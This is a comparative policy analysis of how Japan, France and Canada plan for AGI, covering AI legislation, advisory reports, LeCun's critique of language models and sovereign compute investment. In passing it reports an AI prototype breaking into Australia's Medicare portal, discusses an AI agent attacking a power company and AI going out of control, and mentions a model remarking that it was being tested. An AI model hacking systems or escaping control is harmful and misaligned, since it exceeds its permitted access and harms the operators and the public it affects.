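The cabinet adopted its first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025), and a second on 14 July 2026. Japanese writers call AGI either "AGI" or 汎用人工知能, and superintelligence 超知能. None of these terms appears in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）*, the text of the first plan that the headquarters approved, or in the July text of the same title, which became the second plan. The nearest match is 汎用的 ("generic") in a footnote to the second plan, where officials wrote that Japan needs people who can supply AI suited to a particular workplace instead of generic AI.

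The English version of the second plan, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), sounds more concerned with frontier AI than the Japanese version does. It repeatedly uses "highly capable frontier AI" where the Japanese has only 高性能AI, or "high-performance AI". Even high-performance AI chips become "highly capable frontier AI semiconductors", so the wording probably comes from a search-and-replace rather than a view about AGI.

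In the first plan, officials wanted nearly all citizens, whatever their age, to try AI, but set no percentage target like Canada's 60% of businesses. They hoped Japan's reputation for reliability would help it sell "trustworthy AI", with domestic models trained on good Japanese-language data. They also emphasised robots. Their list of risks covered wrong answers, discrimination, crime, dependence on AI, job losses and cyberattacks, but not AI escaping human control.

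The second plan came only seven months later and contains much stronger language. Officials wrote that AI was changing from a tool into "an entity capable of undertaking decision-making and execution" for organisations and society. They added that automated coding had made "AI creating AI" possible. Both claims describe AI as it was in July 2026, and the plan contains no forecast of what comes next, so they count as neither a mention of human-level AI nor a dated expectation.

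The plan's growth figures are much less dramatic. A footnote gives a projection that faster adoption will add 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, or about 2% over ten years. The same footnote projects public and private investment up to fiscal year 2040 of ¥23.1 trillion in AI for particular industries, ¥10.5 trillion in robots and other "physical AI", and ¥68 trillion in the chips used in such systems. These sums are very large, but the projected growth is consistent with a useful technology that spreads gradually.

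Officials still have a lot of ordinary adoption to achieve. By July, 180,000 government employees had access to the state's AI service, GENAI, but only 8.9% used generative AI in health and care and 12.4% in logistics and transport, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). The same article describes an official sketch of Japan in 2030, in which people receive the public support they need without having to apply for it. This would be a real improvement, and software far below human level could probably deliver it.

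Some of the government's other work assumes more capable AI. An official council that first met in October is considering how AI should affect work reserved for licensed professionals and how the law should treat contracts made by AI agents (Akinai, 2026, *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合*). There would be no need to reconsider these professions' legal monopolies if AI could do only simple tasks such as drafting letters. However, the government could have taken up the question without forecasting AGI, because current models already do some of this work.

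### What advisers and the ruling party said about AGI

The government set up the first of these advisory bodies, the AI Strategy Council, in May 2023. That month the council listed seven concerns about AI, including leaks of confidential data, disinformation, copyright and unemployment, but not loss of control. Its interim report of February 2025 became the basis of the AI Promotion Act.

A later Cabinet Office paper for an expert panel records opinions from a working group on investment. One member argued that models would not soon reach "something like AGI" and that the very fast progress of recent years would not continue. The member added that even an excellent model would need a lot of extra work before it could solve a particular industry's problems. Another comment was that Japan was unlikely to win by competing directly with countries that were years ahead and had vastly larger budgets.

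Both comments support the second plan's main choice to concentrate on physical AI and "vertical AI", which is made for a single field. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Support Vertical AI in 19 Strategic Fields* (2026) gives drug development and police work as examples of the chosen fields. The conclusion reached the cabinet, but the plan does not include the premise about AGI. The comment about AGI shows that at least one adviser based the strategy on an explicit assumption about how capable AI would become. However, it is one unnamed expert's opinion, not a government forecast, and the argument about budgets would justify the same choice by itself.

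If that adviser turned out to be wrong, vertical AI would be the more exposed half of the strategy, because a general system could threaten it just as it could threaten Australia's specialised products. Japanese firms would still have some bargaining power, because they own their data and much of what their skilled workers know is not written down. Physical AI looks safer, since even a highly capable system would need a robot to lift a patient, and Japan is good at making robots.

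The ruling party was more willing to discuss AGI. The Liberal Democratic Party of Japan's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), from April, begins by describing AI's change from "a mere tool to an actor that carries out tasks". It then quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, as telling the party that what people had seen so far was only the prologue to an enormous transformation. Three months later the cabinet used almost the same image of a tool becoming an actor, but did not mention Legg or AGI. The party may have influenced the wording, though by then many people were describing AI agents this way.

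The state-funded Moonshot research programme is the only one of these sources with a date. In 2020 the government gave it the goal of creating, by 2050, AI robots that learn by themselves, adapt to their surroundings and act alongside people. Another 2050 target is an AI system that makes important scientific discoveries through its own thinking and experiments. Officials are unlikely to have chosen 2050 if they had expected such machines by 2030, although a research target is not a forecast. The date also matches forecasts that were common at the time. The second plan promotes both robots and AI for science but does not repeat the date.

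Members of the Diet were more directly concerned with controlling AI. When a lower house committee approved the bill in April 2025, it attached a resolution asking the government to promote research on AI alignment (House of Representatives Cabinet Committee, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議*, 2025). The House of Councillors' resolution of the same title repeats the request. Neither plan uses the term "alignment". The second plan calls for a related measure, building control functions into the design of AI models, but includes no separate budget for it.

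### Could Japan tighten the law quickly?

Defenders of a light law can argue that Japan loses little by promoting AI first and adding duties when AI becomes more dangerous. The Act requires the government to review it as circumstances change, and the cabinet intends to revise the plan every year for now. In July 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised to review the Act so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026).

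The review then moved fast. A working group of seven, mostly academics and lawyers, first met on 28 October, and officials showed it a draft of new legal duties on 11 November, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). A fuller outline followed on 18 November, according to the same outlet's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). It would change the law as follows:

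| | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Outline of amendments, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Companies cooperate with government measures | Providers of high-performance AI take safety measures |
| Information | The government investigates, with no penalty for refusing | Providers report serious harm and answer official requests |
| Government powers | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, then orders |
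| Penalties | None | For ignoring requests or orders |
| Foreign providers | Hard to compel | Covered if people in Japan use their AI to some extent |

The detailed outline came quickly, three weeks after the first meeting, but it still has to become law. The AI Promotion Act took just over a year from the first work of its study group in August 2024 to full effect. The cabinet sent that bill to the Diet on 28 February 2025 (Fukuoka 2025, *AI新法を読み解く*), and the Diet took three months to pass it. If a bill to amend the Act arrived early in 2027 and took as long, it would pass around the middle of the year, and companies would then need time to comply. The median Metaculus date for weakly general AI is September 2027. Even without delays, the new duties might therefore arrive at about the same time as the kind of AI that would make them most necessary.

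Drafting quickly also helps little if the government does not know that AI has become more dangerous. This is the strongest objection to the light law, because Article 16 depends on companies volunteering information, and the November outline acknowledges that some of them did not cooperate with official inquiries. Members of the working group also noted that the article applies once somebody's rights have been infringed, and asked whether the government should be able to demand a report when harm is merely likely. A laboratory that finds a worrying new ability in a model before release currently has no duty to tell the Japanese government.

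Moving quickly also has drawbacks. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained that the public had less than a week to comment on the draft of the second plan, and asked for about a month (Japan Association of New Economy, *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見*, 2026). Similar haste in writing rules with penalties, which affect companies far more than a plan does, could produce badly designed duties.

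The companies that advised the working group disagreed about how strict regulation should be. Anthropic said voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers. Google warned against rigid regulation and opposed duties that would apply before release. Only such duties, however, could stop a model that was dangerous from the day it was released. Each position suits the company that holds it, since Anthropic already publishes much of what it wants the law to require and Google would avoid delays to its products.

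The working group's outline is closer to Google's view. Officials rejected penalties for unsafe AI itself and proposed "indirect" ones. If a company neglected safety, it would face a penalty only after the government had noticed, asked for a report or recommended a fix, and been refused. This process is reasonable for a slow problem with a company that wants to keep its Japanese customers, but it would be too slow if an AI agent were already attacking a power company. At the first meeting, members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties when public safety was at stake.

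The outline would also limit new rules to areas where a risk has taken concrete form, even though it gives "unknown risks" as one reason for the rules. That would clearly include hacking but exclude any ability that no model has yet shown, so the government might have to amend the law again after the next big advance.

The government had settled the main points of the amendment by the end of November, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese technology site IT Home in *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026). One stated aim of the amendment is to deal with AI that behaves unexpectedly and goes out of control. This is the closest Japan has come to a matching measure, but it falls short, much as Australia's frontier duties do, because officials justify it mainly by dangers that have become apparent since 2026. Human-level AI would almost certainly count as high-performance AI under the amended law if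 enough people in Japan used it. The law might not cover a prototype still in a foreign laboratory, like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

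## How does France's AI policy treat human-level AI?

French officials have discussed human-level AI more openly than Japanese ones, mainly to explain why they did not expect it soon. In 2024 a government commission predicted that AI would not replace people in the coming years, and a parliamentary office found no rational basis for forecasts of imminent AGI. In February 2025 France hosted a world summit on AI that focused much more on access and investment than on extreme risks. By autumn 2026 President Emmanuel Macron wanted an international organisation for AI, but he was still urging Europe to invest faster.

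### The AI Commission's report

The government set up the AI Commission in September 2023 under the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive. Its members included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral. The commission published *IA : notre ambition pour la France* in March 2024, with 25 recommendations that would cost about €5 billion of public money a year for five years. The recommendations included a national training plan, a €10 billion investment fund, more computing power in France, easier access to data and fewer administrative rules for public researchers.

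*AI: Our Ambition for France*, the official translation of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's report, introduces AI as "a range of digital tools that are already ubiquitous in our society". This is the digital-economy framing, and it fits the commission's estimate that AI could add €250–420 billion to France's annual GDP after ten years.

A 2024 paper by Aghion and Simon Bunel, *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, explains where such numbers come from. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to growth if it raised productivity as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched the American computing boom of the late 1990s. Over ten years these rates compound to about 14% and 8%, which in an economy of €3 trillion is roughly the commission's range. The estimate is more optimistic than those Australia and Japan use, but the Australian government made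 much the same comparison with earlier technologies.

On jobs, the commission wrote "nous n'anticipons ni chômage de masse, ni accélération automatique de la croissance" (we expect neither mass unemployment nor an automatic acceleration of growth). It added that "dans les prochaines années, l'IA ne remplacera pas l'humain" (in the coming years, AI will not replace humans), which is a prediction with only a vague timeframe. Few official strategies are so frank about what they assume AI will not do.

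Part of the evidence was that French firms employed more people after adopting AI. But these firms may have grown by taking customers from rivals that then shrank, so their hiring is weak evidence of AI's effect on total employment. They had also adopted AI before ChatGPT existed. Although the finding is a reasonable guide to the effects of similar tools, it is a poor guide to the effects of a system that could do most of the work itself.

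The commission's proposal most relevant to extreme risks was a World AI Organisation to assess and oversee AI systems. The proposal did not depend on AI reaching human level, so it does not count as a matching measure.

### What the parliamentary office made of AGI

OPECST, the French Parliament's technology assessment office, examined AGI directly in *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024). The three rapporteurs were a deputy from the far-right National Rally and two senators, one conservative and one Socialist. They defined AGI as a system able to perform any human cognitive task, which is a demanding standard. They judged that it was not a likely, realistic prospect in the short term ("pas une hypothèse probable réaliste à court terme") but was possible in the medium or long term. They wrote that no rational analysis ("aucune analyse rationnelle") justified the claims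 of Ray Kurzweil, Elon Musk and Sam Altman that AGI was almost imminent.

Sabatou and colleagues took the evidence of progress seriously. They wrote that GPT-4 had solved a hard physics problem from the École polytechnique entrance exam, and that a Google DeepMind model had solved an open mathematical problem whose answer was not in its training data. Anthropic's Claude 3 had also generated an unprompted remark that someone seemed to be testing it. They wrote, too, that GPT-4 had reached the level of a mathematics researcher, because Dan Hendrycks, who created the MATH test, had said the model was basically as good at maths as he was. This was too generous, since MATH consists of problems from secondary-school competitions.

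Much of the rapporteurs' reasoning depended on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. Simeon Campos, a witness at their hearings, showed them a projection of computing power up to 2032. They accepted that continued scaling would make AGI "assez probable" (fairly likely), but they called the laws a conjecture and thought progress might plateau.

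As evidence of plateaus in AI progress, the report cited long-standing doubts from Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Oren Etzioni, and more recent ones from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It also cited a 9 November 2024 article in The Information, which reported that OpenAI's next model was a smaller improvement than earlier ones had been. The article was less than three weeks old when the office adopted the report and concerned a single unreleased model, so although it was fair evidence that OpenAI was having a bad year, it was weak evidence about the next decade.

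The computer scientist Gérard Berry gave them a broader objection, comparing AGI to the perfect storage of electricity, a hope that people keep renewing despite repeated disappointment. The comparison is a useful warning about forecasters, who have often been wrong about AI. But it doesn't identify any obstacle to AGI, and engineers have made batteries far cheaper and better without making them perfect.

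The office then described AGI as possible but not at all certain, the singularity as less likely, and an existential risk from the singularity as less likely still. This order must be right if each event requires the one before it, but it doesn't show that the last probability is small. For example, using invented numbers, if AGI has a 50% chance of being developed, a 50% chance of then leading to the singularity, and the singularity has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, the overall risk is 5%. That is a higher risk than any government would accept from a power station.

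The rapporteurs were harsher about the people who worry most about AI. They called the choice between a moratorium on AI research and a transhumanist merger of people with machines a false debate, and repeated the philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's suggestion that technology companies use fear of AI to sell products such as brain implants. This may apply to Musk, who owns a brain-implant company, but not to Yoshua Bengio, whom they list among the signatories of the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

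At the meeting on 28 November 2024 that examined the report, the rapporteurs quoted Marie Curie: "Rien n'est à craindre, tout est à comprendre" (nothing is to be feared, everything is to be understood), according to minutes published by the Assemblée nationale. A little over a year later, a speaker told members of the same office that the report had predicted some of what had happened since, but that other developments were arriving "plus vite que nous ne l'imaginions" (faster than we imagined), according to later Assemblée nationale minutes.

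### Why the Paris summit moved away from extreme risk

Governments concentrated on the safety of frontier AI at summits in Britain in 2023 and South Korea in 2024. In Seoul, leading companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks in time for the next summit, in Paris. France chaired the Paris summit with India, called it the AI Action Summit, and divided the programme among public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance.

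The commission could influence the summit directly because Macron had made Bouverot his special envoy for it. OPECST took a similar view and had asked France to use the summit to end an approach devoted exclusively to risks. The organisers worried that a few companies and countries would keep most of AI's benefits, and they launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects, with an initial $400 million. France also wanted to attract business, and Macron announced €109 billion of investment, largely in data centres.

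The summit's declaration reflects these priorities and does not mention AGI. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) reports participants from more than 100 countries. The English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada describes the rapid development of AI as "a major paradigm shift", but connects this with digital divides and the UN's development goals. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists the declaration's priorities, which include avoiding market concentration, encouraging uses of AI that are good for workers, and making AI sustainable. The list includes safety as one of several qualities AI should have, along with openness, inclusiveness and transparency. The signatories only "note" the companies' earlier promises.

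Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as signatories, and HCAMag later counted 64 signatories, including China. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

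Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. He expected AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted governments to respond far more urgently. Bengio was also disappointed. He had written the *International AI Safety Report* with about 100 experts and published it just before the summit, and he thought leaders had not taken its warnings seriously enough.

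The organisers could answer that the programme still included safety, that France had just created an evaluation institute, INESIA, and that a narrower declaration would have attracted fewer countries. Their concern about dependence also looks more justified after the Anthropic episode of June 2026. But that does not justify leaving out extreme risks. A country that relies on foreign AI has even more reason to care how the developers test it, and the declaration could have asked the companies to account for their Seoul promises without weakening its position on access.

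### Did France's tone change by late 2026?

The national strategy has changed less than the speeches. France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes (2025), reports that the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, mainly strengthened research. The second phase aimed to spread AI through the economy. The government announced it in late 2021 and mostly carried it out from 2023. Macron announced the third phase at the Paris summit, and the government filled in the details over the following months.

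In July 2025 the French government launched *Osez l'IA* (Dare to use AI), a €200 million programme. The government wants every large company, 80% of small and medium-sized firms and half of the very smallest firms to use AI by 2030. Canada has almost the same aim, with a later deadline.

France also held the G7 presidency in 2026, and Macron made protecting children online one of its priorities. At the leaders' summit in Évian in June, von der Leyen raised a more urgent question, prompted by the American action against Anthropic, about who could use the best models. Both subjects concern existing AI.

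Macron used much stronger language on 25 September 2026, when he appeared at the Élysée with Pope Leo XIV and called for an international organisation for AI. Noovo Info's *IA* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, quotes him saying that AI "doit être un serviteur et non un maître" (must be a servant and not a master). This warning would be unnecessary for a tool that only speeds up office work. But it states a moral principle, not a forecast, so it counts as neither a mention of human-level AI nor a dated expectation.

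The proposed organisation was not new either, since the AI Commission had recommended one in 2024. But Macron's emphasis had changed. At the Paris summit he had mostly spoken about what France could gain from AI, and now he was asking who would be in charge of it. Von der Leyen and Albanese made the same shift that month, after a summer of security incidents, so France was not ahead of other governments.

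On 3 December, Macron returned to the older theme and urged Europe to invest in AI faster to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026). The two positions are compatible if Europe needs its own AI to have any influence over the rules. They would conflict if the organisation had to ask its members to slow down, and Macron's principle about masters and servants does not settle which should take priority.

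### LeCun's case against language models

The scientific argument that French sceptics cite most often comes from LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He thinks human-level AI is possible, but that language models are the wrong way to reach it because they lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, real reasoning and the ability to plan.

His argument starts from how these models work. In an interview published by the think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026), Clément Bénesse explains that a language model builds a sentence by adding one word after another, and that LeCun does not believe this design will lead to AGI. LeCun has put part of the objection in mathematical form. Suppose each new word (strictly, each token) has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere it cannot recover from. The chance that an answer of *n* words is still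 right is then:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand words, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-word answer has almost none. On this view, a longer chain of reasoning is more likely to fail.

A further objection is that text gives language models too little information about the physical world. In 2024 LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, around 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models. Children learn from this how objects fall, break and hide one another, which people seldom write down. LeCun therefore wants to build "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings and use those predictions to plan.

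The data comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what the eyes receive barely changes from one second to the next, and children born blind still grow up to reason as well as anyone. The argument about errors is more serious, but its formula assumes that mistakes are permanent, so it doesn't apply to a model that can notice an error and go back.

Claude's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good test. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal mistake, a proof of that length would have about one chance in 24 million of being correct. The proof is correct, so the system that produced it must have been able to discard its errors. LeCun's supporters can fairly point out that a mathematician and proof-checking software helped, which limits what the proof shows about the language model alone. That distinction matters less to a government, which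 has to deal with the whole system, including any checking software its makers add.

The French podcast episode *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, from Zoom Tech, covers the argument that followed. Musk wrote that we had entered the singularity, and Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, thought AI could soon automate much of scientific research, including AI research. LeCun replied that current systems still could not do physical and practical things that a child learns naturally, and that real general intelligence remained out of reach.

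LeCun is right about the child, but OPECST's definition of AGI, like most others, requires only cognitive tasks. A system that could do the work of a lawyer, an analyst and a programmer would transform the French economy even if it could not load a dishwasher. All three men also have a commercial interest in the debate. Musk and Wang run AI programmes built on language models, and LeCun has left Meta to found a company that develops world models.

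Some evidence suggests that LeCun's views reached policymakers. He sat on the AI Commission, although the report does not show which passages he influenced. In their summary, Sabatou and colleagues name him as a specialist who believes AI is still very far from the singularity because it has no common sense or real autonomy. The speaker at OPECST's later meeting also expected world models to overtake language models and perhaps replace them, though the minutes do not attribute the idea to LeCun.

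A government that accepted LeCun's argument about language models would still have to plan for human-level AI, because he said in October 2024 that it would take several years, if not a decade. A decade from then is 2034, the year for which the AI Commission estimated the GDP gain from much more ordinary systems. World models could succeed sooner than LeCun expects, and ministers would then have no extra time to prepare, even if he is right about language models.

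The essayist Laurent Alexandre takes the opposite view in *Les politiques sont perdus face à l'IA*, an interview about his book on the 2027 presidential election. He says AI will surpass nearly all humans in 2027 and that the next president will be in office when superintelligence arrives. Alexandre is a doctor by training and offers little evidence for the date. But the median Metaculus forecast for general AI is November 2030, which is within the next president's term of May 2027 to May 2032.

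## What do Canada, France and Japan expect from computing power of their own?

Canada, France and Japan all want more sovereign compute, meaning AI computing capacity under their own control and law. The next French president will inherit plans for some of Europe's largest computing centres. The three governments mainly want the capacity to serve domestic companies, keep data under national law and reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. None has based its main computing programme on a forecast of human-level AI. In June 2026 a US order took two of the best AI models offline for more than two weeks, so the fear of a foreign cut-off was justified, but more data centres in Canada, France or Japan would have done little to help.

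### Four reasons for building at home

The simplest reason for these countries to want their own computing power is that companies and researchers cannot get enough of it at a price they can afford. This would be a good reason even if AI never improved again.

A second reason is legal control of data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. Hospital records in a Canadian data centre are therefore not fully under Canadian control if the operator is American.

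Governments may also fear that another country will cut off their access to chips, cloud services or AI models. The harm would depend on how heavily a country relies on AI, but a bank that uses AI to find security flaws could already suffer from losing it.

The last of the four reasons is to train frontier models domestically, and it is the only one that depends directly on an expectation of much more capable AI. The largest training runs become far more expensive every year, and a government has little reason to pay for them if last year's models are good enough.

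A government's reasons for wanting its own computing power can be checked against what it builds, because each reason requires a different kind of computing centre. Several medium-sized sites can meet domestic demand, and foreign companies can own them. Legal control requires a domestic operator. Protection against a cut-off also requires a model that no foreign company or government can withdraw. Training a frontier model requires a huge site that one laboratory can use for months.

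### Canada's plans

In June 2024, the Government of Canada (2024) named three problems with relying on foreign computing power: cost, security of access, and the privacy and security of Canadian data. These closely match the first three reasons. That December, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a strategy worth up to C$2 billion (Government of Canada, *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*, 2024).

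The Government of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divided the money into three parts. Up to C$700 million was for commercial data centres, and up to C$1 billion was for public supercomputing, including a smaller secure facility for work such as national security research. Another C$300 million was for an AI Compute Access Fund, which helps companies buy computing time. The government wanted Canada to stay competitive in "the global AI race", but did not say how capable the winning systems might be.

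Canada's progress was slow. Ottawa opened applications to build the main supercomputer on 15 April 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). That was two years after the budget that first announced it. The 2025 budget proposed C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing, according to DLA Piper's *Canada data centres* (2026). A separate December 2024 plan to provide C$15 billion in loans and equity for data centres never started, The Logic reports.

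*AI for All*, Canada's June 2026 strategy, lists more than C$2 billion in existing commitments and adds C$700 million to the Access Fund. It sets 2031 as the date for the supercomputer, later than the median forecast on Metaculus for the arrival of general AI.

Canada's government calls its approach "build-partner-buy". It will build the most important capabilities at home where it can, and otherwise share them with allies or buy what is already on the market. Its main partner is Germany, with which it launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026. The members plan to use common AI models, share infrastructure, do joint research and agree on how to evaluate AI. Together, the two countries could afford a training run that neither would pay for alone. But the strategy includes no budget for the alliance and no plan to train a frontier model jointly.

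Most of the new capacity would be commercial. The government cites an estimate that Canadian companies will need 5.5 gigawatts (GW) of AI computing by 2030. Prospective partners have proposed 850 megawatts (MW) by then, about 15% of the estimated need, and could later expand to 2.3 GW. The government expects hyperscalers to supply much of the remaining need.

The proposals appear to come from an early 2026 call for sites above 100 MW, described in the Government of Canada's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*. Successful applicants would receive a memorandum of understanding, which is non-binding according to the application form.

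The consultancy BCG estimates a much lower need, about 1.3 GW for Canadian workloads in 2030. 850 MW would cover about two-thirds of that. The two estimates probably differ because the government's includes computing for foreign customers, which BCG thinks could add between 1.7 and 6.7 GW. The government does not explain what sort of AI it expects these machines to run, although demand depends heavily on that.

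In its November 2026 budget, Canada's federal government promised Canadian AI companies access to 500 MW of computing capacity through "backstops and offtake agreements", according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026). In an offtake agreement, a customer commits in advance to buying computing time. In a backstop, the government promises to cover some of the loss if the customer cannot pay.

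In an interview reported by Scott, Sean Mullin, a former adviser to the prime minister who helped design the 2024 strategy, said that the pledge seemed aimed at a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Developers need large commitments from customers before anyone will finance a data centre, and they prefer established foreign firms as customers to start-ups with little cash. Mullin thought 500 MW was a lot for now but might be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. His argument is about domestic demand and would hold whether the start-ups were building chatbots or something much more capable.

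Computing centres in Canada are not necessarily sovereign. A 95 MW site in Nova Scotia will run Anthropic's Claude models from late 2027, according to *Anthropic revealed as client for EverWind’s $10B Nova Scotia data centre* (McIntyre, 2026). Canada will gain some investment, but an American company will decide what the machines are used for. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said in September 2026 that Canada had to keep more control over its infrastructure, computing capacity and data, according to *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026).

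### France's private investors and nuclear power

France is relying much more on private money. Most of the €109 billion that Macron announced in February 2025 was to come from foreign investors. The United Arab Emirates promised €30–50 billion for a data-centre campus, and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield promised €20 billion. Together, these two pledges make up about half to two-thirds of the total. The French telecoms group Iliad promised €3 billion.

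Macron compared the sum, relative to the size of the country, with Stargate, a $500 billion American project involving OpenAI and SoftBank. The comparison is fair, since the French sum comes to roughly $1,600 per person and Stargate to roughly $1,500. But OpenAI wanted Stargate to help it build AGI, while Macron was mostly promoting France as a good place for data centres.

His best selling point was electricity. Nuclear reactors generated about two-thirds of French power in 2024, and France exported a net 89 terawatt-hours that year, an average of about 10 GW. In principle, that is enough for seven campuses of 1.4 GW each. Not all of this is available to data centres, because they run around the clock, including on cold evenings when France has little power to spare. Each site also needs a grid connection, which can take years. The state-owned power company EDF tried to shorten the wait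 by offering land that already had connections, with a combined capacity of 2 GW.

The largest project is a 1.4 GW campus that the Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia plan to build at Fouju, south-east of Paris. They intended to start building in the second half of 2026 and open the first part in 2028. Public research has much less computing power. An upgrade in 2025 gave the national supercomputer Jean Zay 1,456 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which need about 2 MW.

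Mistral has moved faster. In June 2025 it announced a computing service with 18,000 newer Nvidia chips, starting at a site south of Paris. Each chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so together they would equal about 45,000 H100s, slightly more than a large EU gigafactory needs to open. Mistral presents the service as a European alternative to American cloud companies, and can also train its own models there. The site therefore serves all four purposes, but Mistral, not the French government, decides how ambitious the training will be.

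The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, warns in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that data centres in France will not solve the problem of sovereignty if their capacity goes mainly to American technology giants.

### Japan's chips, clouds and models

The Japanese government spends far more on making chips than on the computing centres that use them. In late 2024 it promised more than ¥10 trillion of support for chips and AI by fiscal year 2030. The largest recipient is Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make cutting-edge chips in Hokkaido. By November 2025 the government planned to give it about ¥2.9 trillion, or roughly $19 billion, by fiscal year 2027. In April 2024 the government awarded five companies ¥72.5 billion for AI cloud computing, about a fortieth of the amount planned for Rapidus.

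The main official reason is economic security, and another is industrial revival. Under a 2022 law, Japan's government lists semiconductors and cloud services among the goods whose supply it must protect. In a June 2026 draft of its AI plan, Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) names population decline, insufficient domestic investment and stagnant wages as problems that AI should help to solve. A chip factory would add to domestic investment however AI develops.

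Rapidus would protect Japan against losing access to hardware, since most of the world's best chips come from Taiwan. It hopes to start mass production in 2027, but first has to show that it can make such chips reliably and find enough customers. Someone also has to design the chips, and in 2025 Rapidus agreed to work with the cloud company Sakura Internet and the AI developer Preferred Networks on Japanese AI computing. For now, Japan's AI centres depend mostly on Nvidia chips.

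The government also plans to test models from five Japanese companies for use by its own staff, partly on Sakura's cloud, according to *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* from Japan's Digital Agency. Officials want to support local developers and to have models that suit Japanese vocabulary, expressions and cultural values, and neither aim requires a frontier model.

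A more ambitious project fits the fourth reason more closely. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a new company involving SoftBank and Preferred Networks. The company would build a model with around a trillion parameters, intended partly for robots. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to the gigafactories, training it would take about 10²⁶ operations if it used all its parameters for every token. That is probably less than a twentieth of the operations in the largest training run of late 2026, so Japan would have a large national model but not one at the frontier.

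The three countries' reasons compare as follows:

| Reason | Canada | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic demand | The main reason since 2024 | Less prominent than attracting investment | A reason for the cloud subsidies |
| Legal control of data | Yes | Yes | Mainly for government systems |
| Foreign cut-off | Yes, since 2024 | Yes, especially after June 2026 | Yes, mainly for chips and cloud services |
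| Training frontier models | Support for Canadian models, with no dedicated computing centre | Left largely to Mistral | Public money for a large domestic model |

### From megawatts to chips

Megawatts measure how much electricity a site can use, so estimating how much AI it can run means converting them into a number of chips. Nvidia's specification for the DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips, gives a maximum power of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts a chip. Cooling and other equipment raise this to around 1.5 kilowatts, so one megawatt runs roughly 670 chips.

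| Site or plan | Power | H100 chips it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI data centres in 2026 (BCG) | 300 MW | 200,000 |
| Canada's November 2026 pledge | 500 MW | 330,000 |
| Proposals for Canada by 2030 | 850 MW | 570,000 |
| Estimated Canadian commercial need in 2030 | 5.5 GW | 3.7 million |
| Fouju campus in France, when complete | 1.4 GW | 930,000 |
| SoftBank's site at Tomakomai, Japan, when complete | 300 MW | 200,000 |
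| One of the largest American sites of 2026 | About 1 GW | 670,000 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's forecast from late 2025 that five American sites would each reach about a gigawatt during 2026. Canada's AI data centres together have less than a third of that. The proposals for 2030 are much larger, and would give Canada nearly as many chips as the EU wants in all seven gigafactories. But Canada would spread them over several sites and many customers, which suits domestic demand better than a giant training run.

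The conversion understates the gap, because newer chips do about twice as much computing per watt as the H100 and the biggest American sites get them first. Canada, France and Japan will also use better chips by the time they finish building, but the American sites will have grown by then too.

Fouju is the only one of these sites that could rival the American ones in size. It would still be smaller when complete unless the American sites stopped expanding before then. Its owners have not reserved it for a single laboratory.

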